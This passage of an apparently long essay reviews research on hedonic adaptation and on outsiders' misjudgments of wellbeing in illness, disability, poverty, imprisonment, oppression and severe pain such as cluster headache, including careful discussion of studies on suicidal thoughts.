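Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, avoided part of this problem by surveying the same people in 2007 and 2013. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly three-quarters of the 39 patients reported a stable or improved quality of life over the six years, and how disabled they were in 2007 did not predict how they felt in 2013. Because the comparison follows the same 39 people, it can't be explained by unhappier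 patients dropping out between surveys. But it includes only patients who survived the six years and were willing to answer twice.

Some people become locked in gradually through amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 such patients in Poland. Only five had clinically relevant depression, and doctors had diagnosed it in all five before the ALS began, according to ALS News Today's *'Strong Fighters,' ALS Patients with Locked-in Syndrome Report Decent Quality of Life*. But the great majority of ALS patients refuse a mechanical ventilator when their lungs begin to fail, so those who live long enough to take part in such a study are largely people who chose to go on living.

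Researchers know hardly anything about people who cannot move even their eyes. One man in this condition used a brain implant to ask for music and curry, and gave positive answers to yes-or-no questions about his wellbeing. According to Undark, two earlier papers by the scientists involved were retracted after an investigation found flawed analysis and mishandled data, and too few such patients have implants to support any general conclusion.

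Some of the people who died in the first weeks might have adapted if they had lived, so early deaths do not always make survivors' reports too positive. Bruno and colleagues argue that a new patient's wellbeing may take up to a year to settle. They suggest a delay before acting on a request to die, but do not think such requests should be ignored.

Eye-tracking now makes it easier to find out how patients feel in the early weeks. Weckwerth, Gaschler and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic*, used it to question 75 patients on ventilators in a German hospital, 46 of them with spinal cord injuries. Only two of the 95 patients who met the criteria refused to take part, so unlike the French survey, this one did not depend much on who chose to answer. But it excluded patients who were heavily sedated or delirious.

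The patients chose between pairs of pictures, and the researchers scored their choices from −2 to 2. On the choice between trapped and free, those with spinal injuries averaged −1.54, close to the worst possible score, and the others averaged −1.10. Both groups also felt insecure and frustrated, although many patients remained optimistic. A healthy person who imagines waking up paralysed and unable to speak is therefore probably right about how it feels at first, but would be wrong to assume that it keeps feeling that way.

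### Why outsiders expect too little

The most common explanation for outsiders' errors is that they fail to anticipate hedonic adaptation, the return of mood towards its earlier level. Riis and colleagues asked controls to imagine a patient who had been on dialysis for some time, but the controls still predicted low moods. They seem to have pictured the shock of starting treatment and assumed it would last indefinitely.

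The patients, in turn, overestimated how happy they would have been without their illness. They thought their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill, but the healthy controls averaged only 0.83. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients may have been imagining the joy of being cured, which would also wear off. They evidently didn't realize how far they had adapted to their illness, even though they lived with it. Caring for someone who is ill doesn't seem to prevent misjudgments either. In a study that Undark describes, 86 carers of people with ALS and 102 healthy people underestimated the patients' quality of life and overestimated how depressed they were.

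Adaptation can involve several processes. In *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022) object to treating it as always like eyes getting used to the dark. A person may stop noticing a discomfort, or notice it but think it matters less. The person may take up other interests, or other people may arrange things so that the discomfort seldom arises.

Pols and Limburg (2015), in *A Matter of Taste?*, describe how this can happen with a feeding tube, which most of the hospital patients in Rubin and colleagues' survey rated as no better than death. They interviewed eleven Dutch people with ALS who were expecting a tube or already had one. At first, patients tended to see the tube as a symbol of decline and put off the decision for as long as possible. As swallowing became exhausting and frightening, they came to see it as a relief. But some refused the tube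 because they felt it disfigured their bodies.

Another proposed cause is the focusing illusion, in which people estimating the effect of a change think about what would be different and neglect what would stay the same. Someone imagining dialysis pictures the needles and the machine, but treatment takes about nine hours a week, or roughly 8 per cent of waking time. The rest of the time, the patient may be eating breakfast or watching television. The idea is plausible, but Riis and colleagues cite two earlier studies that count against it as an explanation for why people misjudge illness.

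Healthy people also underrate their own moods. The controls' mood averaged 0.83 during the week, but they remembered it as 0.60, whereas the patients remembered theirs accurately. People who underrate how pleasant their own lives are may well do the same for other people's lives. But this can't explain much of the error about dialysis, because the controls were wrong by about 0.2 points about themselves and by 1.08 points about the patients.

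### Do patients use the scale differently?

The explanations so far assume that patients and healthy people mean the same thing by their answers. But after years of illness, someone might call an afternoon "very pleasant" when a healthy person who felt the same would call it only slightly pleasant. This is scale recalibration, a change in what a point on the scale means to a person without a matching change in how they feel. If this fully explained the difference between their answers, outsiders might be right about patients' lives, and patients would be describing low spirits in positive terms.

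People do recalibrate when they rate their health. *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) cites a study in which older people rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health "for someone your age" than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the researchers didn't specify an age, people seemed to compare themselves with others their own age.

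To find out whether this explains the gap between patients and outsiders, Lacey and colleagues recruited 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither from an online panel. Participants rated 25 conditions on a scale from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). The list ranged from dandruff and a long commute to quadriplegia, and included short descriptions of a lung condition and of diabetes.

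Lung patients placed lung disease higher in the ranking than healthy people did, but not diabetes, and diabetes patients did the reverse. Across all 25 conditions, the three groups gave the same average rating and used the same range of the scale. This is the pattern we would expect if patients really saw their own illness differently. If they had recalibrated the scale instead, they should have rated everything higher than healthy people did, and their own illness should have kept the same place in the ranking.

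This is good evidence against a general shift in how patients use the scale, but it covers only part of the gap. Healthy people rated the described lung condition 54.4 on average. Lung patients who said their own condition was similar rated their own quality of life 72.3, about 18 points higher. But lung patients rated the description itself only about three points higher than healthy people did, judging from the reported test statistic. Most of the gap appeared only when patients rated their own lives, and the ranking test did not include those ratings.

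Recalibration could still play a part there, but it seems less likely because people rated their own lives on the same scale just after rating the other conditions. The focusing illusion is another possible explanation. A description of breathlessness draws attention to breathlessness, even in someone who has it, while a question about life as a whole does not. For diabetes, patients rated the description about ten points higher than healthy people did, so the ranking test covers most of that gap.

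The conditions described were also fairly mild. The lung patient, for example, became short of breath after climbing a flight of stairs. Because 0 meant "no better than death", participants could not rate a condition as worse than death. They gave quadriplegia the lowest average rating, 15.5.

Healthy people in this study rated their own quality of life at 82.7, compared with 78.5 for the diabetes patients and 73.0 for the lung patients. Outsiders were right that illness makes life worse, but they overestimated how much.

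### How far people recover

Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, can show how satisfied people were before they became disabled. They give a less cheerful picture than the dialysis study. Accident victims in a small 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues were significantly less satisfied than the controls, as Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, although people often cite the study as showing that paraplegics are as happy as anyone else. The victims were still above neutral, but Weckwerth and colleagues cite a calculation by the psychologist Richard Lucas that the average control was happier than about 78 per cent of them.

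Oswald and Powdthavee used a large British survey that asks people to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. They followed 61 people for at least five years around the time they became disabled. Their average satisfaction was about 4.8 in each of the two years before the disability began, fell to 3.7 in the year it began and rose to 4.1 two years later. In the main statistical analysis, which uses the whole survey, people regained about 50 per cent of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30 per cent after a severe one.

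These estimates depend heavily on the method. Lucas analysed the same surveys and concluded that people hardly adapt to disability at all. Oswald and Powdthavee think the results differ because their preferred model compares people only with themselves in other years, while his also uses differences between people. When they used a model closer to his, most of the recovery disappeared from their results. But when they limited their own model to people who had stayed in the survey throughout, their estimate of adaptation to severe disability rose to more than 60 per cent.

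Survivorship bias is less of a worry here than in the locked-in surveys. Oswald and Powdthavee found that neither becoming disabled nor being dissatisfied made people significantly more likely to drop out the following year. They also doubt that people merely change how they use the scale, because long-disabled people continue to report lower satisfaction than before they became disabled.

Later work mostly supports partial recovery. In *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, Stockel (2023) followed 9,543 people in the UK who developed a lasting illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and self-rated health both dropped sharply, but life satisfaction then recovered more. *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (2010) reports a better outcome for working-age German men, who eventually adapted.

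In *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025) studied more than 3,500 older Europeans who had begun to have difficulty with everyday tasks such as washing or dressing. Those whose difficulties were temporary returned to their earlier level of wellbeing, while those whose difficulties lasted adapted much less. Averaging the two groups together therefore overstates how well people adapt to lasting disability, because some of the improvement comes from recovery.

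This doesn't mean that the typical severely disabled person would be better off dead. In the British survey, severely disabled people rated their satisfaction at 4.05 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.28 for people without disabilities. Their average converts to roughly 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. That is slightly below the balance point of 5.30 in the Happier Lives Institute's pilot, but far above 1.26, where respondents thought life stops being worth living.

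Individuals also differ widely from the average. *Quality of Life in Burn Survivors Post-Discharge* (2026) describes research in which about 60 per cent of patients had fairly stable life satisfaction in the two years after the injury, while about 40 per cent had low satisfaction that continued to fall. Personality may explain some of the variation. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* covers 307 people who became disabled. After four years, those who had been moderately agreeable before the disability were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than those who had been moderately disagreeable.

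*Explaining the disability paradox* (Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2012) analysed a survey of 18,760 people in Switzerland. It found that impairments, such as poor sight, were linked to feeling in bad health only indirectly, through factors such as social support, income, paid work and whether people could still do everyday tasks. A wheelchair user with a helpful spouse and suitable equipment may be able to do most of what they want, while someone with the same impairment who lives alone may not. The data come from a single year and concern health rather than happiness, so they do not prove that support makes people feel better. But they suggest that some of the contentment people report depends on help that others could withdraw. Whether contentment can be trusted when it was formed by having few options is a separate question.

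The effect on wellbeing also depends on the kind of illness. Binder and Coad (2013) compared specific conditions using about 100,000 responses to the British survey. Alcohol and drug abuse had the largest effect, followed by anxiety, depression and other mental illnesses, and then stroke and cancer. Kidney failure and paralysis restrict what people can do but often leave them able to enjoy what remains. Depression directly reduces the ability to enjoy things, so the good moods of dialysis patients are a poor guide to how well people adapt to depression.

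## Poverty, imprisonment and oppression

Most of the bad futures that people describe involve poverty, confinement or control by others rather than illness. If outsiders misjudge such lives as badly as the healthy volunteers misjudged dialysis, the sceptical argument applies well beyond medicine. But the dialysis researchers recorded what outsiders predicted and then measured how patients felt, while most research on poverty, prison and tyranny measures only how the people affected feel. A report that these people are happier than one might expect is not by itself evidence that outsiders' expectations were wrong.

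### Poverty

The best-known finding comes from *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), for which Biswas-Diener and Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, in brothels or on the streets. Their average satisfaction with life was 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 3, slightly below neutral, according to figures quoted in *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012). Students at Calcutta University averaged 2.43, and people living on the pavement averaged 1.60. But the respondents were satisfied with many parts of their lives, including their families (2.50) and food (2.55).

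The paper concludes that slum dwellers are "more satisfied than one might expect". In extracts reproduced in *How can the slumdwellers, prostitutes and homeless people of the poorest place*, the researchers attribute the low expectations to the focusing illusion, in which outsiders think about the poverty and forget family, friends and religion. That may be right, but the researchers don't appear to have asked any outsiders to predict how satisfied slum dwellers would be. Biswas-Diener later wrote in Outlook India's *It's Bliss In Belgachia* that people in Calcutta were not faring "as badly as I had thought", but that is one visitor's impression.

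*The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness* (Biswas-Diener and Diener, 2006) describes a small survey of 29 customers at a filling station in Fresno, California. Of these, 21 mentioned begging as a way homeless people get money. Only four of the 78 homeless people interviewed in the city reported begging, while 36 earned money from day labour. Outsiders can evidently be wrong about how poor people live, but the researchers did not ask the customers how happy they thought homeless people were.

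Aknin, Norton and Dunn (2009), in *From wealth to well-being*, asked 429 Americans to rate their own lives from 0 to 10 and to guess the rating of someone at each of ten household incomes. The guesses were fairly accurate for incomes of $90,000 and above but much too low for incomes of $55,000 and below. In a second survey, 315 people also underestimated how happy they themselves would be on a low income, so contempt or pity for the poor can't fully explain the error.

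The sceptical argument depends on this kind of evidence, but the evidence covers a narrow range of hardship. Only 19 people in the first survey had household incomes under $5,000, and everyone belonged to an online panel. A family living under a tarpaulin in Calcutta is much worse off than almost all the respondents.

People also underrate the happiness of others who aren't poor. Ipsos' *Perils of Perception* asked people in 40 countries what share of their compatriots say they are happy. The average guess was 44 per cent, but the actual figure was 86 per cent. As Our World in Data's *Collective pessimism and our inability to guess the happiness of others* (2017) explains, the actual figure counts everyone who chose "very happy" or "rather happy" in the World Values Survey, and some of those guessing may have had a stricter idea of happiness. If this pessimism is general, it would make people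 too gloomy about a free and prosperous future as well as a constrained one. But general pessimism can't explain the results on income, because the guesses about richer households were about right.

### Long prison sentences

*Behavior and Adaptation in Long-Term Prison Inmates* (Zamble, 1992) followed 25 prisoners for more than seven years from the start of their sentences. Their low mood and boredom decreased considerably, and Zamble found no sign of general deterioration. But the prisoners did not come to see life in prison as more rewarding or report fewer problems. They seem to have become less distressed by a life they still thought was bad.

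Larger studies have more mixed results. *Mental health symptoms during imprisonment* (2018) covers 1,664 Dutch men questioned three weeks after they arrived in custody. The men still in custody after 3, 9 and 18 months were questioned again, and their symptoms remained above the level in the general population. *Longitudinal trajectories of mental health problems and their association with reoffending* describes research in which the most distressed prisoners improved and the least distressed got worse. Some of that would happen by chance, because people with an extreme score tend to score closer to the average the next time.

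*Mental wellbeing among people in prison in Scotland* (Tweed, Gounari and Graham, 2021) compares prisoners with people outside, using a questionnaire of 14 statements, such as "I've been feeling optimistic about the future", that gives a score from 14 to 70. In 2013, men in prison averaged 43.6. Men in the most deprived fifth of Scottish areas averaged 49.7, after an adjustment for age, and Scottish men as a whole averaged 50.5. Men in prison were therefore much further below the national average than men in the poorest areas were. People usually notice a change of about three points.

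Some of the gap must have existed before prison, since many prisoners already had mental illnesses or very hard lives. Fewer than half of those eligible gave usable answers. Still, someone who answers "some of the time" to every statement would score about 43.6, which is poor wellbeing but hardly constant misery.

None of these studies asked outsiders to predict the prisoners' answers. They show that many prisoners adapt somewhat but remain worse off than people outside, as a sensible outsider might have guessed.

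Suicide is stronger evidence than a low score, because the person has chosen death over the life they had. Tweed and colleagues note that self-harm and self-inflicted deaths had risen substantially in prisons in England and Wales. In a typical recent year, about one prisoner in a thousand there dies by suicide, several times the rate outside. The risk is highest soon after arrival, so some of these people might have adapted had they lived. But prison staff watch those at risk and remove the means, so the number of deaths understates how many prisoners want to die. Studies of how prisoners feel years later also leave out those who killed themselves.

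### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in prolonged solitary confinement typically spend 22 hours or more a day alone in a cell. One of the most disputed studies of its effects comes from Colorado's prison department (Colorado DOC, 2010). Researchers approached 302 prisoners, of whom 55 refused or withdrew, and tested the rest every three months for a year. They compared prisoners in segregation with prisoners in the general population, dividing both groups into those with and without mental illness. Another group lived in a psychiatric prison.

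The researchers had expected segregation to worsen prisoners' symptoms, one of the few cases in which outsiders recorded a prediction. On average they were wrong, as all the groups improved slightly at first and then stayed about the same. But all the groups had more symptoms than people outside prison, so the results don't suggest that isolation is easy to bear. Critics, including the psychologist Craig Haney, objected that prisoners in segregation had often been isolated before their first test, and that some of the comparison group also spent time in isolation. Either problem could hide real harm. The study also followed prisoners for only a year, while some spend decades alone.

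Records of self-harm suggest a much worse condition. *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (Kaba et al., 2014) covers almost 245,000 admissions to New York City's jails. Only 7.3 per cent of the admissions included any time in solitary, but that group accounted for 53.3 per cent of the acts of self-harm. Prisoners with serious problems are more likely to end up in solitary, and some hurt themselves to get moved out of it, but those who did so still found isolation bad enough to injure themselves to escape. In experiments, people at ease also tend to underrate how painful solitary confinement is, whereas the sceptical argument relies on them overrating it.

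### Life under authoritarian rule

Average reported wellbeing under authoritarian governments spans nearly the whole range found across countries. The *World Happiness Report 2025* uses Gallup polls from 2022 to 2024 in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10. The United Arab Emirates, where hereditary rulers hold power, averaged about 6.8, roughly the same as the United Kingdom. Afghanistan under the Taliban averaged about 1.4, the lowest of any country.

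These averages can't isolate the effect of tyranny, because the Emirates are rich and Afghanistan is extremely poor after decades of war. People who fear their government may also give safe answers, although a question about one's own life is less dangerous than one about the ruler. The pollsters didn't ask foreigners to guess the results, so we can't tell from these polls whether outsiders underestimate them.

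The Afghan figure is strong evidence against the view that people can adapt to nearly anything. It is close to 1.26, the level at which the Happier Lives Institute's UK respondents thought life stops being worth living, although Afghans might set that threshold lower.

Some people have risked death to leave oppressive states. At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall between 1961 and 1989, most of them trying to get across. Their attempts don't show that they thought life in East Germany was worse than death, because the risk could make sense even if they thought it was better. Let *E* be the value of staying, *W* the value of life in the West, and *p* the chance of dying on the way, with death counted as zero. The attempt makes sense if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *E*. If *W* is 7, *E* is 5 and *p* is one in ten, the attempt is worth 6.3, so the person has reason to go.

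The worse the odds that people accept, the stronger the evidence. Someone who leaves with only a one in ten chance of surviving must, by the same calculation, value staying at less than 0.7. Refugees may also take risks for their children's sake or on principle, which the calculation ignores. Because the most desperate people are often among the first to leave, surveys of those who stay can make a regime look more tolerable than it was. People could not escape a worldwide tyranny by crossing a border, and AI might help to make such a tyranny permanent.

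### Testimony from slavery and the camps

Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery in Maryland in 1838, wrote in his *Narrative* (1845) that he had often found himself "regretting my own existence, and wishing myself dead". He thought he would have killed himself if he had not hoped to be free. He was judging from experience that a life under oppression was barely worth continuing, and his judgment depended on the prospect of escape, so a slave without that hope might have judged differently.

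Testimony of this kind is a small and unusual sample. Slaveholders kept most enslaved people from learning to read and write, and abolitionists published the narratives that would help their cause. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, argued in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) that survivors are not the true witnesses, because those who experienced the worst did not come back. He also observed that suicide was rare in the camp, and thought this was because prisoners were too absorbed in hunger and exhaustion to think about death. Its rarity therefore may not show that they wanted to live. Extreme deprivation can leave people unable to judge whether their lives are worth living.

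### Adaptive preferences

Some of these studies found that people were content, but their contentment may not show that their lives are good. It may be an adaptive preference, meaning a preference or contentment that people form because they have few options, usually without noticing. Unlike scale recalibration, an adaptive preference can leave someone sincerely content. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. He contrasted adaptive preferences with deliberately learning to want what one can have.

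The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to argue against measuring welfare by happiness or satisfied desires. People with no hope of anything better may train themselves to enjoy small mercies, and their answers about their own welfare then conceal what they lack. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with under 3 per cent of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme taught them to see it as wrong.

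These examples give us strong reason not to conclude that poor people need nothing because they don't complain. But Sen and Nussbaum were mainly asking what a society owes its members, not whether those members' lives are worth living. Nussbaum argues that some conditions fall below what human dignity requires, however the people living in them feel. A mother in bonded labour may live far below that standard and still have good reason to want to see her children grow up. Even if she enjoys her evenings with them, her employer wrongs her just as much.

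If we discount people's reports that they are content, we have less evidence about their lives and no added evidence that death would be better. To conclude that death would be better, a critic needs a theory on which the absence of freedom or dignity outweighs everything else the person has. Outsiders' preferences also adapt to their circumstances. Someone who has always had privacy may find life without it unthinkable because they have never had to live that way.

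Another reply is that lowered expectations explain good moods less well than they explain stated satisfaction. People judge how satisfied they are by comparing their lives with some standard, so lowering the standard raises their answer even if nothing has improved. Reporting how they feel right now requires much less comparison. If the dialysis patients had only lowered their hopes, it would be odd for their recorded moods to be so good.

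Oppression may shape moods too, though. *‘Sedative Coping’, Contextual Maturity and Institutionalization Among Prisoners Serving Life Sentences* (Crewe, 2024) describes how people suppress their emotions to cope with very long sentences, with effects that can continue after release. It draws on the University of Cambridge's *Life imprisonment from young adulthood*, a project that re-interviewed 120 people, some after release. A prisoner who has learned to feel very little may truthfully report a calm afternoon. That calm is better than anguish, but suppressing emotion may also dull joy and affection, and a scale that measures only distress would not detect that loss.

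### The case of Calcutta's pavement dwellers

The 2006 study by Biswas-Diener and Diener is a good test of both the objection and the replies because it measured satisfaction and feelings in the same people. The researchers interviewed 67 pavement dwellers in Calcutta, 41 residents of a tent camp in Portland, Oregon, and 78 homeless people in Fresno. Participants rated their lives and said how often they had felt various emotions in the past month, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). In the table, good feelings are the average of affection and joy, and bad feelings are the average of anger, sadness, guilt and worry.

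| | Calcutta | Portland | Fresno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly income | $24 | $270 | $358 |
| Life satisfaction (5 to 35, neutral at 20) | 22.2 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Satisfaction with income (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.41 | 2.68 |
| Satisfaction with housing (1 to 7) | 2.38 | 3.28 | 3.17 |
| Satisfaction with family (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Good feelings (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.29 | 4.45 |
| Bad feelings (1 to 7) | 4.11 | 3.63 | 3.98 |

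The people in Calcutta were the most satisfied with their lives, but they were the only group that had bad feelings more often than good ones. This is what we would expect if they judged their lives by a lower standard. They were more satisfied with $24 a month than the Americans were with more than ten times as much, which Biswas-Diener and Diener take as a sign of how much such ratings depend on people's standards. The satisfaction score alone would probably make these lives seem better than they were.

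But the pavement dwellers had not come to like everything about their lives. They rated their housing very low and were less satisfied with their health than the Americans were. Their high ratings for family also have an obvious basis, since many lived with their relatives, while homeless Americans were often estranged from theirs. Those who shared their stretch of pavement with more people tended to be more satisfied. Company is a real good, so it would be strange to dismiss the satisfaction it brings as mere adjustment to hardship.

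Their satisfaction with food (5.37) has two possible explanations. Biswas-Diener and Diener suggest that people may expect so little that any meal pleases them, or that they may be hungry and so enjoy what they eat. The rating mostly reflects low expectations if the first explanation is right, but if the second is, the pleasure is as real as anyone's.

The evidence on feelings is weaker than the dialysis patients' mood records. People had to remember a whole month, the list had four bad emotions and only two good ones, and asking how often someone feels joy doesn't measure how strong it is. The differences between the three groups' emotions were also only marginally significant overall. Even the satisfaction score is unstable. In the 2001 study, pavement dwellers in the same city scored 1.60, clearly below the neutral point of 2.

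If happiness is all that matters, and the month's feelings are a fair guide, these lives were close to neutral and perhaps slightly below it. If people's own judgments count, or family ties are good in themselves, the lives were probably worth continuing. The researchers didn't ask whether anyone would rather be dead. On all of these views, a life near neutral is nothing like a life of torture, but it was clearly unjust that people had to sleep on a pavement, at risk of eviction by the police, in a city where others had homes.

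## Extreme pain, which outsiders tend to underrate

Outsiders expected dialysis patients to be far unhappier than they were, but people who are not in pain tend to underrate how bad intense pain is. Someone who feels fine may know that a kidney stone hurts terribly but still not grasp how much they would give to make it stop. Psychologists call this an empathy gap, and they also use the term for other strong states, such as hunger, craving and fear.

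Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, explain how the gap arises. To judge how someone else feels, people first ask how they themselves would feel in that situation, then adjust for differences between themselves and that person. When students read about three hikers who had to go without food for days in Alaska, 79 per cent said they had imagined themselves in the hikers' place. People do this even for situations they could never be in. Male students did it for a woman whose baby nearly died at birth, and female students for a man with testicular cancer.

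Any mistake people make about their own reactions carries over to their judgments of others. People who are comfortable are bad at predicting how they would react to pain, because pain changes what they pay attention to and what they want. Everyone has been hungry, thirsty and in pain many times, but Van Boven and colleagues found no sign that this experience corrects their predictions.

### Four experiments on torture

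Most laws against torture define it by the severity of the pain, so officials have to estimate pain they don't feel. In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) tested whether people in this position are too lenient. Participants judged how painful an interrogation method was and whether it amounted to torture, some of them while experiencing a mild version of the same kind of pain.

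In the first experiment, some participants played a game that made them feel excluded. They thought solitary confinement was more painful than the other participants did, and were more likely to call it torture and to say it should be forbidden.

The researchers asked students about sleep deprivation at the end of an evening class, after a full day's work. These tired students judged the method more harshly than people who were not tired.

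In the third experiment, people with an arm in ice water expected more pain from being kept in a cold cell than people in no discomfort did. But those who had felt the ice water only minutes earlier expected no more pain than people who had not felt it at all. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Crossing the Line* (2011), Loewenstein concludes that people can empathize with pain only while they are feeling it.

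These results do not show which group was wrong, because people in pain might exaggerate. The researchers tested this in the fourth experiment, in which some participants stood outside in the Chicago cold, and concluded that the people who were not in pain were underestimating it.

That conclusion rests on tests that used discomfort mild enough for volunteers to bear. Nobody can ethically run the same test with real torture, so the claim that people underrate torture is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. It would be odd if people misjudged how a cold arm feels but correctly imagined days in a freezing cell. The samples were also small and consisted of students, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain.

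### How well the finding holds up

An earlier experiment with real consequences supports the idea of an empathy gap but complicates it. Read and Loewenstein (1999), in *Enduring Pain for Money*, recruited 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois. Most of them held a hand in water at 2°C for 30 seconds, while a control group only heard a description of the task. Everyone then considered 15 offers of $1, $3 or $5 to keep a hand in the water for between one and nine minutes. The researchers said they would draw one of the offers at random a week later and hold people to their answer.

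People who had not felt the water accepted 9.9 of the 15 offers on average, while those who had felt it accepted 4.2. But the two groups gave almost identical ratings of how intense and distressing the pain was, or would be. They may have meant different things by the same number, or those who had not felt the water may have known in the abstract that it would hurt but given this too little weight when offered money. Either way, a person could rate torture at nine out of ten and still underrate it when making a choice.

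The experiment also counts against the claim that people can empathize with pain only while feeling it. Some participants made their choices a week after touching the water, and they still accepted far fewer offers than the control group:

| | Offers accepted straight away | Offers accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the water while concentrating on the cold | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Felt the water while concentrating on a manual task | 2.6 | 5.6 |
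| Never felt the water | 9.9 | not asked to wait |

Those who had concentrated on the task seem to have partly forgotten how bad the water was, but those who had concentrated on the cold do not seem to have forgotten. Read and Loewenstein also cite a 1984 study, done outside the laboratory, of pregnant women who had given birth before. Many said they did not want an anaesthetic for the next birth and later changed their minds, so memory of pain evidently helps people judge how bad it will be, but not always enough.

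Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the torture experiments. Several related studies point the same way:

- Kellogg Insight (2011) describes other work by Nordgren's group in which people who had just experienced social exclusion were more sensitive to how unpleasant it is.
- *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a double-blind trial in which students took either a common painkiller or a placebo and then heard loud blasts of noise. Those who had taken the painkiller found the noise less unpleasant and thought other people would too.
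- In *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments*, Chinese students in pain from ice made more sympathetic moral judgments than students who were not in pain.

The Chinese result also suggests another explanation for some of the answers about torture. Pain may make people kinder in general without making them better at estimating pain. That could help explain why people in pain were more willing to forbid an interrogation method, but not why people who were comfortable underestimated the cold.

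*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, a preregistered study, had a weaker result. It used a placebo to dull pain in one of each participant's hands. The researchers expected this to reduce empathy specifically for others' pain in the same hand, but it did not. They found only exploratory signs that empathy had fallen in general. In *Feeling the pain of others is associated with self-other confusion*, people who found it painful to eat cold food were more likely to feel pain when they watched someone else do so, another sign that past experience can help.

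People who are not in pain probably underrate it. How much they underrate severe pain is unknown, because these experiments all used mild or brief pain.

### Conditions that people do not get used to

Underrating a pain that lasts a minute has little effect on a judgment about a whole life, but it matters more if the pain persists and the sufferer never gets used to it. Jølstad (2023), in *Adaptation and illness severity*, argues that debates about adaptation have mostly overlooked conditions that people don't adapt to. The most likely examples are chronic pain and some mental illnesses, and people also find it hard to adapt to cancer and stroke.

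Jølstad discusses two explanations. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thinks that people normally adapt to a steady situation by no longer paying attention to it, and that pain and depression prevent this. A man who uses a wheelchair can forget about it while he watches a film, but severe pain would keep interrupting him. Binder and Coad, whose British data showed how badly mental illness affects wellbeing, suspect that uncertainty also matters.

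A study of bowel surgery supports the second explanation. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman 2022), a review for the Happier Lives Institute, reports that people whose operation could be reversed were less satisfied with their lives than people whose operation was permanent. Those with the permanent operation seem to have accepted their situation more easily because they had no change to expect. By the same reasoning, repeated harm that comes without warning should be especially hard to adapt to, because the victim can neither ignore it nor build a routine around it.

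The evidence that outsiders underrate these conditions is strongest for depression. Jølstad cites research in which depressed patients valued their own state of health lower than the general public did, whereas patients usually value theirs higher. Coleman describes a 2016 study by Greene and colleagues in which respondents expected people to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia, although people tend to adapt better to paraplegia.

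Depressed people's low ratings of their own health may be accurate even if depression makes them judge everything bleakly, because feeling that everything is bleak is a large part of what makes depression bad. This bleakness is a stronger reason to doubt their judgments about whether life will be worth living later on, since those are partly predictions about recovery.

The evidence about chronic pain is less direct. Coleman cites a study in which people with chronic pain were less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments. This suggests that chronic pain is very bad, but not that outsiders underrate it. Coleman also cites research in which symptoms of depression and anxiety were much more strongly linked to unhappiness than extreme pain was. If outsiders imagine that severe pain always destroys happiness, they could even overrate some of the chronic pain that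 doctors ordinarily see.

### Cluster headache

Cluster headache is among the most painful conditions known. It causes attacks of severe pain around one eye or temple. Untreated attacks last from 15 minutes to three hours and can come up to eight times a day. Most patients have the episodic form, in which bouts of attacks alternate with at least three months free of pain. In the chronic form, the attacks continue with little or no break. Kamm, Straube and Ruscheweyh (2025), in *Der Cluster Headache Impact Questionnaire*, note that patients find it hard to plan anything because they cannot predict the attacks, which also often disturb their sleep.

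In *Clinical factors influencing the impact of cluster headache*, 190 of 224 patients (84.8 per cent) scored in the most severe category on a standard questionnaire about how headaches affect daily life. A more direct sign of how bad the attacks are is what patients think during them. Van Obberghen, Fabre and Lanteri-Minet (2025), in *Cluster headache suicidality*, report figures from a 2019 Korean study by Lee and colleagues, who asked 175 patients whether they had ever had suicidal thoughts, and when:

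| | During an attack | Between attacks | Between bouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it would be better to die | 64.2% | 4% | 0% |
| Thought of killing themselves | 35.8% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Planned suicide | 5.8% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Attempted suicide | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0% |

The figures for the time between bouts come from only 54 patients. Most of them had at some point thought during an attack that it would be better to die, but hardly any had thought so once the pain stopped. The attacks therefore seem bad enough to make death look preferable while they last, even to people who otherwise want to live. This doesn't settle whether such a wish should decide the matter.

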